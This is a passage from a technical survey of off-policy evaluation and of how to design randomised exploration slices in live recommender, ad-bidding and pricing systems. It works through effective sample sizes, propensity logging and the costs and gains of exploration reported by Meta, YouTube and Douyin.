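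The proof assumes that visitors and their potential responses come from the same distribution throughout. Suppose a shop shows page A to 10,000 visitors in one week and page B to 10,000 in the next. In the first week, 10% of visitors would buy from page A and 9% from page B. In the second, when people are buying presents, 13% would buy from A and 12% from B. The logged sales rates are therefore 10% for A and 12% for B. With an estimated propensity of 0.5 for each page, the weighted estimates are the same, so the shop chooses page B, which is worse in both weeks. More visitors in the same two weeks would not correct the error, but would make the result look more certain. If the shop had randomised within each week, it would have measured about 11.5% for A and 10.5% for B.

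Strehl and colleagues give an example in which an ad's budget runs out after the first day. On the second day the system can show only the other ad, so that ad's true propensity is 1, but its frequency over the two days is 0.5. Using this frequency as the propensity makes the estimate for the old policy on the second day twice its true value. A policy that prefers the first ad scores zero on the second day's data, even if that ad is better.

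When two versions of a policy run side by side on different servers, comparing them avoids the problem of changes over time. The comparison requires a similar assumption, that among visitors with the same recorded features, the choice of server is unrelated to anything else that affects the reward. This is plausible if a load balancer assigns requests at random, but not if one server handles Europe and the other Asia. A partial check is to compare rewards in situations where both versions made the same decision. If the rewards differ, the visitors probably differ too. Variation between servers or over time doesn't help evaluate a setting that no version ever used.

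### Structure and simulators

Knowledge from outside the log can justify a prediction for an untried action. Jin and colleagues work out the case where rewards and the chances of moving to each next situation are linear in a list of known features φ(s,a). The penalty then becomes

Γ(s,a) = β · √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a))

where Λ adds up the products of the features over the log, plus a small constant, and β sets the confidence level. What matters now is whether the log covers an action's features, not whether it contains the action itself.

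For example, a shop might have n records each of no offer, a discount alone and free delivery alone, but no records of the two offers together. If the offers' effects on sales add up, the shop can predict sales for the combination as (discount) + (delivery) − (no offer). The standard error is √3 times that of a single group's average, so the prediction is as precise as the average of n/3 direct records of the combination. A method that treats every action separately would give the combination the maximum penalty. But if both offers win over the same hesitant customers, their effects don't add up, and the shop couldn't tell this from the log.

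Weaker assumptions can still rule out some untried settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes pricing algorithms that assume anyone who buys at one price would also buy at a lower one. Suppose a log with randomised prices shows that 30% of visitors buy at $80 and 20% at $120, earning $24 per visitor at either price. A price of $20 can't do better, since it would earn only $20 per visitor even if everyone bought. A price of $100 would sell to between 20% and 30% of visitors and earn between $20 and $30 per visitor, so it is worth testing.

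The survey also includes simulations of algorithms that set prices live and assume that demand falls smoothly as the price rises. When the best price was low, they earned about 98% of the possible profit, against 84% for an algorithm that learned about each price separately. When the best price was high, they earned slightly less than that algorithm (96% against 98%).

When decisions are made in sequence, a simulator can supply situations that the log lacks. The second section's warehouse had few records of high stock levels, but we know that tomorrow's stock is exactly today's plus deliveries minus sales. An engineer can therefore replay recorded demand under a new ordering rule and calculate stock levels that never occurred. This works only if demand doesn't depend on stock and the log records true demand. If shelves were sometimes empty, recorded sales understate what customers wanted.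 A model fitted entirely to the log, such as the chiller plants' first neural networks, doesn't include any such outside knowledge.

### Adding a little live data

Hybrid methods combine a log with new data from the live system. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) trains a Q-function on both. The learner can find good behaviour in the log instead of by trial and error, and the live data corrects the values of actions that it overrates. In the paper's experiments, the method beat leading offline, online and hybrid algorithms on difficult benchmarks, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare.

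The method is provably efficient, but the proof assumes that the log covers a high-quality policy and that the environment's structure isn't too complex in a specific mathematical sense. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) proves that, for problems with finitely many situations and actions, combining a log with live exploration can require less data than using either alone.

A few live records can be more useful than a very long log. In the four-setting example, 18 trials of the fourth setting with an average reward of 0.9 would raise its score from −1 to 0.524, just above the second setting's 0.520. If the average were only 0.62, it would take about 256 trials to reach the second setting's score. The pessimistic rule would never select the fourth setting without those trials, so someone has to schedule them or build randomness into the live system.

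## How should a randomised slice be designed?

A team that wants records of untried actions has to decide how its live system will vary its choices, how often, and for whom. Four schemes are common:

- Uniform choice: the system usually follows the incumbent policy but, with probability ε, picks evenly among all K actions. Engineers call this ε-greedy.
- Noise around the incumbent: the system shifts a numerical setting by a random amount or multiplies it by a random factor, as Bottou and colleagues did with Bing's ad reserves.
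- Softmax: the system picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(α × predicted reward). At α = 0 the choice is uniform, and as α grows the action with the highest score gets nearly all the traffic.
- Plausible options: the system picks at random from a short list that a model or a set of rules considers reasonable.

### What a uniform slice yields and costs

Suppose a target policy always picks one action that the incumbent never picks. Under uniform choice that action has a propensity of ε/K, so about nε/K of the n records match the target, and all of them have the same weight. The effective sample size is therefore nε/K. With 10 million decisions, ε = 1% and K = 100, that is

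10,000,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1,000

Suppose a slice logs 100,000 decisions, each chosen uniformly at random from 100 actions. About 1,000 of them will match a target policy that always picks one action the logging policy never uses. If users click on that action 5% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for its click rate runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The interval is the same for a target policy that picks a different unused action for each visitor and has the same click rate, because a random choice among 100 actions still matches it 1% of the time. The same 100,000 decisions can therefore be used to evaluate any number of target policies.

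Most new policies agree with the incumbent in many situations. If a new policy differs from the incumbent in a share d of situations, the effective sample size of the whole log is about nε/(Kd), or 10,000 when d is 10%. Analysing only the random decisions would still give 1,000, because it discards the ordinary traffic on which the two policies agree.

Randomising a fraction ε of decisions lowers the average reward per decision by ε × L, where L is the average loss when the system chooses at random instead of following the incumbent policy. If random choices get clicks 2% of the time and the incumbent's get them 5% of the time, L is 0.03. With ε = 0.01, the overall click rate falls from 5% to 4.97%, a loss of 3,000 clicks over 10 million decisions.

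Dividing the total number of lost clicks, nεL, by the effective sample size gives K × L, or three lost clicks per effective record. This ratio doesn't depend on ε or n, so a larger ε collects the data sooner but loses just as many clicks per effective record. To reduce that loss, a team has to randomise among fewer options or better ones. If the slice chose among ten plausible options that lose one percentage point on average, a target policy that uses one of them would have 10,000 effective records for a total loss of 1,000 clicks, but the log would contain nothing about the other 90 options.

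### Choosing among plausible options

Microsoft later switched its support assistant, whose ε-greedy log had such a small effective sample size, to a scheme of this kind. Karampatziakis and colleagues criticise ε-greedy for treating every option except the preferred one as equally plausible, and for exploring just as often when the best answer is clear as when it is doubtful.

The engineers couldn't use softmax at first because the assistant's rules returned only a single best answer, and the search modules that supplied the other candidates scored them on different scales. Instead, they ranked the rules' answer first, sorted the other candidates by a rough transformation of their scores, and gave each rank a fixed weight. A candidate's propensity was its weight divided by the total weight of the available candidates.

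In the fourth section's example with 20 actions, ε-greedy gave the preferred action a propensity of 0.905 and each of the others 0.005. Suppose a ranked scheme also gives the preferred action 0.905, but gives the second-ranked action 0.04, the third 0.02 and each of the last 17 about 0.002. The table shows the effective share of the log under each scheme for a new policy that departs from the preferred action in half of all situations.

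| What the new policy chooses when it departs | ε-greedy | Ranked weights |
|---|---|---|
| The second-ranked action | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| One of the last 17 actions | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Ranking helps if the rough scores correctly identify the alternatives worth exploring, and hurts otherwise. In Microsoft's data, the ranked scheme gave much more stable offline estimates than ε-greedy had. But the estimates came from two different production systems, and the team had rebuilt the second one, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

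Karampatziakis and colleagues also report that they couldn't distinguish the effect of careful exploration on business metrics from ordinary fluctuations. This suggests that exploration didn't cause large losses, but small ones could have gone undetected. To reliably detect a fall in the click rate from 5% to 4.97%, a company would need about 8 million decisions in each of two groups.

Li and colleagues kept the best option in every decision. In their week of data from a commercial search engine, about 15 million page views, each action was a set of candidates. The set always included the top-scoring candidate, and candidate i joined it with probability

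1 / (1 + exp(λ₁(s₁ − sᵢ) + λ₂))

where s₁ is the top score and sᵢ is the candidate's own. The researchers tuned λ₁ and λ₂ so that these probabilities stayed between 0.1 and 0.9, and so that a quality measure based on human judges' labels didn't fall severely. Users still got reasonably good pages. The propensity of a whole set is a product, however, so with four optional candidates the rarest set can have a propensity of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A log of this kind also can't evaluate any policy that leaves out the top candidate.

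The problem is much larger when a system shows a list of results. In another part of the Microsoft assistant, a model cut about 3,000 possible solutions to at most 18, and the assistant showed up to six. Six solutions from 18 can form about 13.4 million ordered lists, so choosing uniformly among them would almost never produce the same list twice. Karampatziakis and colleagues suggest starting with only the first position, which also gets the most clicks.

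When a model scores all the options on one scale, softmax is the usual choice, and it gives every option some chance of being shown. It works badly when there are very many options. Suppose the best of 10,000 items has a predicted click rate of 10% and nearly all the rest are close to zero. If each item's weight is e^(α × predicted click rate) and α = 71, the best item has a weight of e^7.1, or about 1,200, and each of the others has a weight of about 1. The poor items together then get almost 90% of the traffic.

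Douglas and colleagues simulated this problem with a target policy that chose evenly among 200 items. With 1,000 records, the best softmax policy had about 50 times the mean squared error of choosing evenly from a short list of the 181 highest-scoring items. Sampling roughly in proportion to the predicted reward, instead of its exponential, did nearly as well as the short list with 1,000 records and equally well with 100,000. When the target policy is known, they suggest a short list with about as many items as the target uses.

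If the model underrates an item and leaves it off a short list, more data won't correct the mistake, because the item is never shown. On the news and sport website, the model predicted 0.8 for morning news and 0.5 for morning sport, although sport was really the better choice. Softmax with α = 10 would show sport to 4.7% of morning visitors and soon reveal the error. With α = 20 it would show sport to only 0.25%, and a list of one would never show it.

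### Narrow noise for everyone or wide noise for a few

With a numerical setting, a team also has to choose how far to vary it. Compare 5% noise for everyone with 50% noise for 1% of traffic. Let u be the relative deviation from the incumbent setting, and suppose the average reward is

r(u) = r₀ + gu − cu²

where g is the slope at the incumbent and c the curvature. The noise is symmetric around zero with standard deviation σ, so the term gu averages out and each randomised decision loses cσ² on average. If the system randomises a share f of n decisions, and s is the standard deviation of rewards around the curve, then

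average cost over all traffic = f · c · σ²

information about the slope = n · f · σ² / s²

information about the curvature = κ · n · f · σ⁴ / s²

Information here means one divided by the squared standard error. The slope formula is the one used for the hotel's random price changes. The curvature formula comes from the same regression result, with u² as the predictor. The variance of u² is κσ⁴, where κ depends only on the shape of the noise distribution (0.8 for a uniform distribution).

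fσ² is 0.0025 for both designs (1 × 0.05² and 0.01 × 0.5²), so they have the same average loss and give the same information about the slope. But fσ⁴ is 100 times as large for the slice, so the slice gives 100 times as much information about curvature. The expected loss for each exposed user, cσ², is also 100 times as large.

For example, take 10 million visits that earn $1 on average with a standard deviation of $2, a curvature of $0.40, and uniform noise.

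| | 5% noise for everyone | 50% noise for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised visits | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Range of settings | ±8.7% | ±87% |
| Total cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss per randomised visit | $0.001 | $0.10 |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Standard error of the curvature | 0.28 | 0.028 |

The slope gives the direction to move the setting, but the distance also depends on the curvature, because the best deviation is g/(2c). If the slope is 0.08, the best setting is 10% above the incumbent. Even if the team knew the slope exactly, an error of up to one standard error in the curvature could put its estimate of the best setting anywhere from 6% to 34% above the incumbent with narrow noise, and from 9% to 11% with the slice.

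The table uses only the randomised visits. If the team also fits the curve to the 99% of visits at the incumbent setting, the slice gives about 220 times as much information about curvature as the narrow noise, instead of 100 times as much.

These results assume that the loss stays quadratic out to 87% from the incumbent. If the loss were proportional to the size of the deviation, the slice would lose a tenth as much reward as the narrow noise, and if the service stopped working at extreme settings, the slice could lose far more. The results also assume that the noise is symmetric and independent of the situation, and that rewards are equally variable at every setting. Finally, they assume that a user's setting doesn't affect other users' rewards or that user's later visits, which is less plausible for a change of 50% than for one of 5%.

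Even if the curve isn't quadratic, a team could also use about 11,500 records from the slice to evaluate a policy that draws its settings evenly from 40% to 60% above the incumbent, whereas the narrow log has no records for this.

However, narrow noise is enough for a team that can accept improving in small steps. Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, simulated a marketplace trying to find the best payment for freelance suppliers. Each day it randomly offered each supplier 0.5 more or 0.5 less than the current payment, estimated the slope, and moved the payment in the better direction. Starting from 30, the payment quickly settled near the best value, about 17. Offering everyone the same random payment between 10 and 30 each day also led to a reasonable final choice, but it cost much more because the platform sometimes had to use very poor payments, and because daily swings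 in demand, which same-day comparisons between suppliers remove, obscured the payments' effects.

Finding the slope also does less harm to each user as a service grows. With 100 times as many users, a tenth of the noise gives the same precision and does each user a hundredth of the harm. But a program that follows the slope stops at the nearest peak, and its data would not reveal a better setting much further away.

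### Designing the log around a known target

If a team already knows which policy it wants to evaluate, it can choose propensities that make the estimate as precise as possible. For rewards of 0 or 1 in a single situation, let π be the target policy, b the behaviour policy and r(a) the mean reward of action a. If b covers every action the target uses, the variance of the importance-weighted estimate is

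(1/n) · [Σₐ π(a)² · r(a) / b(a) − V(π)²]

where V(π) is the target's true value. Only the sum depends on b. Douglas and colleagues solve for the best b under different states of knowledge:

- If the team knows neither the target nor the rewards, and every action must have some chance, uniform choice is best in the worst case. For any other b, the target might always pick the action with the lowest propensity, so the best protection is to make all the propensities equal.
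- If the team knows the target but nothing about the rewards, it should run the target itself.
- If the team knows both, it should make b(a) proportional to π(a) · √r(a).

The last rule resembles Neyman allocation, a survey sampling method that draws more people from groups whose answers vary more. It favours rewarding actions because a record with a reward of 1 adds its whole weight to the weighted sum, while one with a reward of 0 adds nothing, so the records with a reward of 1 cause most of the variation.

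Douglas and colleagues illustrate the rule with two actions whose mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. The target picks the better action only 10% of the time, so its value is 0.18. The rule gives the better action a probability of 0.25:

0.1 × √0.9 / (0.1 × √0.9 + 0.9 × √0.1) = 0.25

The bracketed variance is then 0.112, against 0.148 if the team runs the target itself, so the team needs about a quarter fewer records. The average reward during logging is also higher, at 0.30 per decision instead of 0.18. When a target always makes the same choice in a given situation, this advantage disappears, and running the target is the best design. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) also finds that running the target can be worse than other designs when some actions have more variable rewards than others, or when the aim is to compare the target with a baseline.

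In practice, a team has several candidates and only rough predictions of reward. To handle several candidates, the rule replaces π(a) with the root mean square of their probabilities. Suppose nine candidates always pick A, a tenth always picks B, and the rewards are equal. The weights are √0.9 and √0.1, so B gets 25% of the traffic instead of 10%. If the slice is designed around inaccurate predictions, its log can give worse estimates than running the target policy. Douglas and colleagues advise moving each prediction towards the average for that situation, and further when the predictions are noisier.

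They also give a test for whether a rare action is worth sampling. Adding it to the log is sure to reduce the mean squared error if its propensity exceeds 1/(r(a) · (m + 1)), where m is the expected number of records from that situation. With 10,000 records and a click rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.2%, or about 20 displays, which would produce one click on average.

A good match can greatly reduce the number of records needed. In the second section's simulation, 1,000 targeted records did as well as 100,000 uniform ones. But that simulation favoured a narrow log, because it had only one situation and the target used only ten items.

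A team with an existing log can design its new data collection to fill the log's gaps. Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, choose the new propensities to minimise the variance of the estimate from the old and new data combined. They found this can reduce variance substantially more than simpler ways of adding data.

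### Sampling where two policies disagree

Often the question is only whether a new policy is better than the current one. In an ordinary A/B test, both groups spend much of their traffic on actions that the two policies choose equally often, which contribute nothing to the difference between them. Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, instead sample each action in proportion to

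|π_new(a) − π_current(a)| × √(remaining uncertainty about its reward)

The remaining uncertainty is the average squared error of a baseline prediction. The method estimates this error from an older log and subtracts the baseline prediction from the rewards to reduce their noise.

Suppose the current policy shows three items with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the new policy shows them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the items have equal click rates and the baseline is zero, the best design never shows the first item and splits the traffic evenly between the other two. With 42% of the traffic, it matches the precision of a balanced A/B test analysed with the same kind of weights.

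In Gupta and Maji's simulations with 25 to 75 actions, their better version needed 39% to 51% as much traffic as such a balanced test to reach the same mean squared error. With 10,000 decisions, it detected the true difference 1.5 to 2.1 times as often as the balanced test, but still in fewer than 40% of runs, because the difference was only half a percentage point.

The traffic figures leave out the historical log of 10,000 or 30,000 uniformly random decisions that the simulated design relied on. The method also minimises error without regard to users' rewards. In the three-item example, it shows the third item to half of all users, although the current policy shows it to a tenth. The resulting log is poorly suited to evaluating a third policy that uses the first item. Gupta and Maji make 5% of their decisions uniformly at random, mainly to protect against underestimated uncertainty, and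 this also leaves a few records of every action.

### The case for uniform data

The main argument for uniform data is that it can be used to evaluate policies nobody has thought of yet. If 100,000 random decisions cover 100 actions evenly, any later policy has at least about 1,000 effective records, whichever actions it chooses. If they cover only the ten actions that look best today, policies that stay within those ten have 10,000, but a policy that uses any of the other 90 can't be fully evaluated. A team that keeps its logs for years, or shares them with other teams, will probably have questions that data selected using today's model couldn't answer. Uniform data also isn't affected by a scoring model's errors.

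A team could also split the random decisions, drawing half uniformly from all actions and half uniformly from the ten favourites. Each favourite would then have 5,500 records and every other action 500.

This argument works for short lists of actions. With 10,000 items, 100,000 uniformly random decisions give an average of ten records per item. A personalised target policy would match only about ten records in total, so the data could in principle be used to evaluate new policies, but the estimates would rarely be useful.

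Even when a team wants to cover every action, it can often do better than spreading the randomised traffic evenly. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, describe a common industry practice in which a company keeps at least 95% of the production policy's reward by giving that policy 95% of the traffic and splitting the other 5% evenly over all actions. They instead look for the design that makes the smallest propensity of any action as large as possible while guaranteeing the same minimum reward.

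If nothing is known about the rewards, guaranteeing a fraction of the production policy's reward requires keeping every action's probability at or above that fraction of its production value, because all of the reward might come from one action. In Zhu and Kveton's example, the production policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the company wants to keep 80% of the reward. The minimum probabilities are therefore 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 0.20 to distribute. Their method, water-filling, adds this to the rarest action until its probability equals that of the next rarest, then raises both together.

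| Design | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production policy | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 80% production, 20% uniform | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.547 |
| 55% production, 45% uniform | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.480 |
| Water-filling | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.480 |

The mixture with 45% uniform choice is the most random mixture that still meets the guarantee. It is less efficient than water-filling because it gives some of the spare traffic to actions that already have plenty. For a 95% guarantee, water-filling gives action A a propensity of 0.145, compared with 0.112 under the 95/5 mixture. This yields 30% more records of the rarest action at the same guaranteed minimum.

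If the production policy always picks the same action, a mixture with the right proportions is already optimal, because every other action starts with zero probability. Water-filling therefore helps when the production policy already spreads its choices unevenly.

Some knowledge of the rewards can allow more exploration. Suppose production chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the company wants to keep 90% of the reward. Mixing 90% of the production policy with 10% uniform random choice raises the rarer action's probability to 0.23. If earlier data shows that the common action earns roughly twice the reward of the other, Zhu and Kveton's design can raise that probability to 0.33. If the rarer action is the better one, the design can split traffic evenly between the two. A later section covers reward guarantees and limits on which actions a system may try.

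### Randomising by user or by request

A 1% slice can contain 1% of users or 1% of requests. If each user makes 20 requests, randomising by user gives 1% of users randomised decisions on all 20. Randomising by request affects about 18% of users at least once, but most of those only once. Both methods randomise the same number of decisions, but randomising by user concentrates any harm on fewer people.

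Randomising by request usually gives more precise estimates than randomising by user. When a user has the same setting throughout, that user's 20 rewards all reflect whatever makes that user unusual. If ρ is the correlation between two rewards from the same user and m is the number of requests per user, the variance of a group's average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent records. For m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, that factor is 2.9. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) describes video playback experiments in which Facebook compared the two methods. For the number of times playback stalled, the standard errors were about three times as large when each user had one setting as when the setting varied from video to video, so randomising by user would need about nine times as much data for the same precision.

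But the two methods also gave systematically different estimates. The likely reason is interference within a session, where the setting for one video affects how the next one plays. A policy in full use would apply to every video, so randomising by user comes closer to measuring its effect. Randomising by user also suits effects that build up over time, such as users losing patience with poor recommendations, because a user with a 5% chance of the alternative on each request will almost never receive it 20 times in a row.

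*Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) draws a similar distinction in advertising. Randomising by user measures how much the ads change the average user's behaviour, while randomising by bid measures the effect of the average ad display. The two results usually, but not always, agree.

The product can also restrict the choice of randomisation unit. According to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), most online experiments randomise by user, but business software often needs to treat everyone under one contract alike, and a website that can't identify its visitors may have to randomise each page view. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a compromise that randomises each pair of user and item. In its example, every user sees a random 5% of news feed stories with the comments hidden, and a given story looks the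 same each time that user returns to it. Microsoft's assistant similarly sets its random seed from the user and the question. An analyst should not count repeats of the same pair as new random draws.

Li and colleagues randomised by both user and page view. They selected a small random group of users by browser cookie, then made a new random choice for each page those users saw. Only that group saw randomised pages, and the log still contained variation within each user's visits.

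Neither method is enough when users compete with each other. If a marketplace raises the payment for 1% of its suppliers, more of them will want to work, and there will be plenty of jobs for them. If it raises the payment for everyone, more suppliers share the same jobs, so each gets fewer and the effect is smaller. Wager and Xu correct for this with a model of how supply and demand adjust. The other common solution is to randomise whole markets, such as countries, but a company with 200 million customers in 100 countries would have a sample of only 100.

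### Recording the exact probabilities

The benefits of random choice depend on knowing each option's probability of being chosen, or propensity. Propensities are easiest to record when the system makes the decision, because they can depend on details that no one can reconstruct later. For example, if a ranked scheme gives three options weights of 10, 4 and 2, the second option has a propensity of 4/16, or 0.25. If a business rule removes the first option for a particular user, the second option's propensity rises to 4/6, or about 0.67.

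Estimating propensities afterwards can lead a team to choose the wrong policy without any warning, as Jeunen and London (2023) show in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*. Their example has two items and two groups of users, whose proportions can vary. Suppose 40% of users are fans of a niche item and always click on it, while the other 60% never do. Everyone clicks on a popular item 70% of the time. The old system shows the niche item to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, and the log doesn't record who is a fan.

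Overall, the system showed the niche item in 42% of records, so the team uses 0.42 as its propensity. The estimated click rate for showing it to everyone is then

(0.40 × 0.90 × 1) / 0.42 = 0.86

The popular item's estimate is 0.70, so the team would pick the niche item, even though only 40% of users would click it. With the exact propensity of 0.90 for the fans, the niche item's estimate would have been 0.40 × 0.90 / 0.90 = 0.40, which is correct, and the team wouldn't have needed to know who the fans were.

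The checks from the fourth section don't catch this error. The recorded frequencies match the propensities because the team calculated the propensities from those frequencies. Jeunen and London prove that the average weight is still 1 for every target policy, so that check passes too. More data doesn't help either. Their simulations used 2 million records, and the estimates still favoured the wrong item unless the old system had chosen almost at random.

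A useful record includes the probability of every available action after all filters are applied, and the action the user received. Microsoft's assistant also records the candidates that its business rules excluded, so engineers can check offline when a looser rule would allow new actions. Karampatziakis and colleagues recommend keeping these records separate from ordinary diagnostic logs. Developers may expect little effect from changing a field in a diagnostic log, but the same change in a learning log can make every later estimate wrong.

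## What have randomised slices gained and cost in live systems?

Meta, YouTube, Douyin and Airbnb have all trained live systems on deliberately varied traffic and published some of the results. Only Meta and YouTube reported how much the variation hurt performance while it was running. Most of the gains came partly from new algorithms, so they don't directly measure the value of the data.

### Meta's noisy bids

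Meta's software sets a bid for each advertising campaign every minute. To collect training data, Korenkevych and colleagues multiplied each bid by a random factor centred on 1. They tried several amounts of noise and settled on a standard deviation of 5%, which lowered performance by about 0.5%. This was close to the largest loss they would accept for two weeks, even on a fraction of traffic. If the loss grows with the square of the noise, as in the last section's model, a standard deviation of 10% would have lowered performance by about 2%.

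The resulting log covered about 200,000 campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions. Campaigns averaged only 6,000 decisions each, or about 60% of the minutes in a week, because the record ended early if a campaign ran out of money or the advertiser stopped it. The researchers then used conservative Q-learning to adjust about two dozen numbers in the existing bidding formula.

Two week-long A/B tests, each covering about 50 billion ad displays, compared the new numbers with the old ones. The first found a gain of 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%). Meta then launched the new version and ran the second test with the old version as the challenger. That test found that the new version gained 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%). If the tests are independent, their combined estimate is about 0.165% (0.08% to 0.25%). The same method had gained more than 0.5% in Meta's simulator, at least three times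 the gain measured in the live tests.

Nobody trained a second version on bids without noise, so the tests can't show how much of the gain depended on the noise. But the old formula always made the same bid in the same circumstances, so a log of its ordinary bids would have had the same problem as the data from the hotel whose price always followed demand.

### How long the gain takes to repay the cost

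Suppose a slice contains a share f of traffic for T days and performs c percent worse than usual. The new policy then runs on all traffic and performs g percent better than the old one. The number of days until the gain equals the loss is

f · T · c / g

For a 5% slice, Meta's figures give 0.05 × 14 × 0.5 / 0.165, or about 2.1 days. Korenkevych and colleagues say only that they used a small percentage of traffic, so the table shows three possible sizes. The last column uses the lowest gain in either test's confidence interval.

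| Assumed size of slice | Days to repay at a gain of 0.165% | Days to repay at a gain of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 12 |
| 20% | 8.5 | 47 |

Even in the least favourable case, the later gain makes up for the 0.5% loss in under two months, if it lasts that long. This assumes that the loss and the gain use the same measure of performance. The calculation leaves out engineers' time, the earlier trials of other noise levels, and the delay between collecting the data and launching the new policy.

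It also adds up gains and losses across different advertisers. An advertiser whose campaigns spent all 14 days in the slice would need 14 × 0.5 / 0.165, or about 42 days of equal spending under the new policy, to recover the loss. Reducing the slice from 20% of traffic to 1% would affect fewer advertisers but wouldn't shorten that recovery time. An advertiser who ran one campaign during those two weeks and never returned would recover nothing.

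### Random recommendations on YouTube

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) reports separate experiments on the harm and benefit of random choice. The model was one of several that proposed videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside each video. It gave every video a probability, and the usual system proposed the most probable ones. The random version always kept some of the top videos and drew the rest from a longer list of probable ones.

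In the first experiment, a small slice of users got the random version, which sampled directly from the model's own probabilities (softmax at temperature 1). The training process stayed the same. Watch time didn't change significantly. A separate ranking model still scored the proposals before users saw them, which probably removed many of the worst ones. The paper gives no confidence interval for this result, so a loss of a few hundredths of a percent may have gone undetected.

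The second experiment tested whether the random data improved the model. The researchers divided users into three groups:

- 90% of users got recommendations without random choice, and both models trained on their data.
- 5% got recommendations without random choice, and only the ordinary model trained on their data.
- 5% got random recommendations, and only the exploratory model trained on their data.

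Each model therefore learned from 95% of users, and random recommendations supplied about one-nineteenth of the exploratory model's data. Users of the exploratory model watched for 0.07% longer, or about two and a half seconds per hour of viewing, a statistically significant difference. This figure includes any harm from random recommendations, because these users were still getting them.

This is the best controlled of the live comparisons because the two models had the same amount of data and training method. Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain once all users got the random version, but they don't report one.

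A change to how the model learned raised viewing time by 0.85%, about 12 times the gain from the exploratory data. The change, introduced after the random version had launched, corrected for the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. But the corrected model also learned from logs that contained random recommendations, so the correction might have helped less without them.

### A slice for new videos

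A later YouTube system explored recently uploaded videos, which had little or no viewing history. According to *Online Matching* (2023), between 1% and 2% of traffic went to exploration, and YouTube frequently reshuffled the users in this group. Each of these users saw an exploratory video at a fixed position on the page. The rest of the traffic got the best videos the system had found so far, mixed with proposals from other sources.

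The exploration was more selective than a uniform draw. The system scored each video by its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, then picked at random from the top five. Filters had already removed videos that failed safety or quality checks.

The table compares user engagement with the existing recommender in week-long tests. The last column weights each group by its share of traffic.

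| Share of traffic exploring | Exploring traffic | Remaining traffic | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.16% | +0.08% | +0.078% |
| 2%, with three times as many new videos | −0.19% | +0.15% | +0.143% |

With the 1% slice, the total gain was about 50 times the total loss, mainly because 99 users benefited for every user in the slice. Engagement with new videos also rose by 5% and 8% in the two designs, which helps the creators of those videos.

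Not all of this comes from the exploratory data. The existing recommender had no equivalent system for finding new videos, so the tests measure the combined effect of the data and the new algorithm. A simpler version that ignored how closely each user matched a group's interests also used a 1% slice but gained only 0.03%. Without confidence intervals, it's hard to know how much of the gap between 0.03% and 0.08% is noise.

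The system normally took about 45 minutes to learn from a viewing. When the researchers added 20 minutes to this delay, the total reward from explored videos fell by 12%, and when they added 40 minutes, it fell by 23%. Longer delays reduce the reward because the system keeps showing poor videos until it receives feedback on them.

In another experiment, each exploring group contained 6% of traffic and the average loss was 0.05%. *Online Matching* attributes the smaller loss to faster learning, because each group had three times as much traffic as the 2% slice and slightly fewer videos to explore. Multiplied by each group's share of traffic, the loss is 0.003% of all engagement, slightly less than the 0.0038% from the 2% slice. With the fixed random choice described in the last section, tripling the slice would have tripled the total loss. A system that quickly drops bad options can avoid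 this, but its log is less useful for evaluating policies that would choose those options.

### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the gain

An A/B test compares users who get exploratory recommendations with users who don't. If a single model learns from both groups, any discovery improves recommendations for everyone, so the difference between the groups doesn't include that benefit.

Suppose 5% of users get exploratory recommendations, which reduce their engagement by 0.2%. The resulting data improves the shared model, which raises everyone's engagement by 0.1%. The exploring group ends up at −0.1% and the other group at +0.1%, so a test comparing them shows a 0.2% loss. Yet engagement across the whole service rises by 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.09%. A team that relied on the test would switch off the exploratory slice even though it increased overall engagement.

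Chen and colleagues avoided this by keeping the two small groups' data apart and training two models. *Online Matching* describes another solution for the 6% groups, which is to divide the videos as well as the users. The researchers split about 10 million new videos into ten sets and gave each experimental group its own set, so a video that exploration made popular in one group couldn't appear in the other.

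Both solutions have drawbacks. Separate models must each be trained, and each learns only from the exploration in its own group, so the test may understate what a larger programme would achieve. Dividing the videos gives users in both groups a smaller collection to choose from than usual.

Dividing the videos let the researchers count how many new ones reached various levels of daily views. Exploration increased that number, but this doesn't show that users were better off. The best evidence of a lasting effect on users comes from the earlier design, in which the researchers withheld the new system from some users for several weeks. Daily active users were 0.04% higher with the system. That would be 400,000 more people a day for a service with a billion daily users, but the comparison again measures the combined effect of the algorithm and the data.

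### Wide variation in Douyin's bonuses

Douyin, a Chinese video app, pays some users a small bonus for watching an advertisement to the end. The app has to offer the bonus before it knows what the advertiser will pay. In *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on logs in which the app had varied each offer at random, uniformly between 50% below and 50% above its usual value. In a sister app, the range was 70% either way.

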